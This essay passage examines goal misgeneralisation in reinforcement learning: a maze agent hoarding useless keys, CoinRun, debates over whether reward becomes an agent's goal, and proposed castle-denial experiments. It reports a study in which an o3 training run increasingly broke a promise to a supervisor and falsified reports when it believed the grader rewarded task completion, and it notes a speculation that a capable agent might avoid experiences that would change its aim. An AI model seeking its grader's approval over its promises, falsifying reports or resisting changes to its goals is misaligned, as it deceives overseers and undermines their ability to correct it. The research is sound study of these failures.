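If the castles were made worthless, they would no longer help the agent win. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) similarly made half of the keys useless to a trained agent in a single-player maze with keys and chests. The experiment tested the strongest sense of "internalise", in which an agent pursues something that has stopped helping it, but it did not test denial because the maze has no opponent.

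### When keys became plentiful

The agent picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

An agent that collects k keys in a maze with c chests can open at most min(k, c) chests. Every key can open another chest in a training maze with four keys and eight chests, but any key after the fourth is useless in a test maze with eight keys and four chests.

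The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Koch and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys it collected. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so spending 50 steps on surplus keys reduces the discounted reward for the last chest by about 5 per cent. Occasionally the agent lost much more because it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, while chests stayed closed.

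During training, an agent that pursued keys only to open chests would have behaved much like one that pursued keys for their own sake. In the test mazes, their behaviour would differ. The rules are the same and opening chests is still rewarded, so an agent that pursued keys only as a means would collect enough of them and then open the chests.

In 2022 the team revised the paper as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation, a term they credit to Rohin Shah, means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. This is a different problem from a badly chosen reward. OpenAI Five may have chased Roshan because its reward overvalued him, and if so the chase scored well on that reward, whereas the key collector did badly on its own reward.

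### A goal or a habit

Koch and colleagues describe the agent's learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They ascribe an objective to an agent if doing so helps predict its behaviour, without assuming that the network represents that objective. So their description also fits an agent with a habit such as "walk to the nearest key, and open any chest on the way". That habit was hardly ever wrong in training, so the learning algorithm would have done little to change it.

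Two details suggest that the agent followed a fairly simple rule, though it cannot have memorised a series of moves, because the mazes varied. Its network had no memory and chose each action from a single image, so it could not detect over the course of a game that extra keys were going unused. The agent also tried to collect keys that it already held. A rule of walking towards anything that looks like a key would produce this behaviour, which would gain nothing for an agent that wanted to own keys.

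To test whether an agent has a goal of owning keys or a habit of walking to visible ones, researchers could add a button that puts two keys into the inventory, and give the agent a memory and a chance to learn what the button does. With no key in sight, an agent with the goal should still use the button, while an agent with the habit should ignore it. Removing all the chests would not distinguish the two, because the agent would collect keys either way.

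The team's experiments with CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, show another difficulty in identifying an agent's goal. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent's value function also gave high values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

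However, when the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy did not simply pursue what the value function rated highly. A researcher who found that a game agent's value function rated a castle highly could therefore be wrong about what its policy would do under new rules.

### How a wrong goal survives training

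An agent can learn the difference between a means and an end only if training includes situations that separate them. In CoinRun, the failures became rarer as Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, up to 11 per cent of them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

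Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a wrong goal can survive training if situations where pursuing it lowers the score are rare enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and castles are useless in 1 per cent of training games. Even if an agent that always fights for castles scores 0 in all of those games, its average score falls by at most 0.01. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best possible score, it can stop at this agent's policy. Now suppose castles are useless in 90 per cent of later games, and fighting for them lowers the score by more than 0.5 in each. The same agent then falls short of the best possible score by more than 0.45 on average.

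The theorem shows only that training can end this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend choosing training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that fought for useless castles would then train on many situations that contain them. In their grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

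Self-play varies the opponent but usually keeps the rules the same. It may therefore produce very few games in which denying the enemy's objective is useless, and an agent could become extremely strong without learning to distinguish denial from winning.

### Two accounts of what reward does

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In a complex environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn much reward, so a single simple reward can be enough to produce them. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that received only +1 for winning a game and -1 for losing. In Go it learned to balance influence with territory, and attack with defence. They expect subgoals such as foraging, fighting and fleeing to arise in the same way. In an example that involves denial, a squirrel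 that acts only to avoid hunger may need to bluff about where it has hidden its nuts, so that others do not steal them.

On this view, an agent rewarded for winning should learn denial wherever denial helps it win. If it keeps learning, it should give denial up once denial no longer helps. Silver and colleagues emphasise agents that continually adapt, and they do not guarantee how quickly an agent will learn. The key collector does not contradict them, because it had stopped learning before the test.

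TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis almost meaninglessly vague and says the argument for it amounts to repeated assertion. The charge of vagueness has some force when the hypothesis is used to explain denial, because "it helped the agent to win" could explain nearly anything a winning agent does. The explanation becomes testable once someone specifies in advance when the denial should disappear. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to treating reward as a single number. Splitting a reward into categories, as Tencent did, would not by itself answer that objection, because Tencent's agents still added the categories into one total.

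Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is best understood as a signal that changes the agent by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. This does not guarantee that reward will become the agent's goal. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this in November 2022 as not true in general. The essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly from experience, without a model of the environment, including the method that trained the key collector.

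Turner's example is a robot that people reward, by pressing a button, for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever leads the robot to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button delivers the reward, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its past decisions were about rubbish. Some people reply that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. For example, if the rewarded goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

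On Turner's account, an agent trained on wins could learn to aim at winning, to pursue some goal involving castles, or to follow a routine for contesting them, and all three could earn the same reward in training. The agent might then keep denying castles to the enemy after this stopped helping it win. The key collector fits this account well, but one agent in one maze cannot show how often agents come to pursue a means for its own sake.

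Both accounts predict that an agent rewarded only for winning can learn denial, so records of ordinary play cannot decide between them. They differ over what the trained agent is likely to aim at, which the replies to Turner's essay also debate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that training should favour choosing actions for their expected reward, because in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world this will tend to beat trying to complete the task. Steve Byrnes countered that the task and the reward may coincide in an agent's early experience, so it could come to want either or both. A capable agent that wanted the task might then avoid experiences that would change its aim. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if the reward always differs slightly from the task, since paying attention to the reward would then always earn a little more. A later forum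 question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

Finnveden's argument applies to OpenAI Five, because its shaped reward differed from winning. With a win/loss reward, the task and the reward match exactly, so an agent gains nothing extra by attending to the reward.

### A language model and its grader

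Newer evidence on this dispute comes from a language model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, to find out whether the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

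They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

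| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also planted beliefs about harmless matters of coding style and averaged the results of 14 tests. In later stages, the model again sided more with the grader, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. Its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

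These results are closer to what Christiano expected than to Turner's main claim. But Turner had noted that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking, and had not analysed models that first learn from text. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure does not separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

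The finding carries over poorly to most of the game agents discussed here. A language model can form beliefs about graders and training because it has read about them, whereas an agent trained from scratch on one game has not. FTW did, however, receive its previous reward as an input. The finding is more relevant to language models that play games, like the one trained on Freeciv. The method could be more widely useful, since researchers could give two copies of a game agent opposite evidence about whether castles matter and measure how far their behaviour diverges.

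### Making denial stop paying

None of the team-game studies described so far includes a test like the one with keys and chests. Such a test could use a game in which a castle produces gold only while an engineer works in it, and each team has four engineers. Training maps would have four castles, so every castle a team keeps from the enemy would leave an enemy engineer idle. Test maps would have twelve castles, enough for both teams to employ all their engineers and leave four castles empty, so keeping the enemy out of a spare castle would not reduce the enemy's gold.

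The researchers would need to separate denial from hoarding, because an agent might occupy spare castles just as the key collector picked up spare keys. They could do this by letting players burn castles, which takes a castle from the enemy without giving it to anyone. An agent that spent troops on burning spare castles would be denying them to the enemy rather than hoarding them.

Denial should be merely useless in some games and harmful in others. In the useless version, the troops have nothing better to do, so the agent is equally likely to win whether it contests a spare castle or ignores it, and further training does not discourage the old behaviour. In the harmful version, sending troops away exposes the base and lowers the chance of winning from 50 to, say, 42 per cent.

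The meaning of the result would depend on whether the agent can adapt. An agent cannot adapt if its training has stopped and it has no memory. If such an agent keeps fighting for spare castles, the behaviour could be a goal or a habit, as with the key collector. Researchers could then give it another way to keep the enemy out, such as destroying a bridge, which they would first have to teach it to do in games without castles. If it destroyed the bridge to keep the enemy out, a habit of marching to castles could not explain that.

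An agent with a memory could learn during a game that spare castles are useless, even after its training has stopped. It would first need practice at noticing such changes, in games where the value of other things, such as mines, varies but castles stay valuable. Otherwise, training would teach it directly to ignore useless castles. If the agent then stopped occupying spare castles but still used troops to keep the enemy out of them, it would be hard to argue that it hadn't noticed the change. This would be the best evidence that it pursued denial for its own sake.

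If the agent keeps learning, the version in which the behaviour reduces reward would show how long the behaviour lasts. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) gives some reason to expect the behaviour to change. It describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved and came to pursue the coin, without any information about reward in those levels. That agent used an algorithm designed for this purpose, so an ordinary one might adapt more slowly or not at all.

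Denial might persist through further training only because the agent had never tried leaving a spare castle alone. The researchers could make it do so in some games, so that its training included the better results. If denial then faded, they still could not tell whether it had been a goal or a habit, because training on wins and losses can weaken either. They would therefore need to run the bridge test before the further training began.
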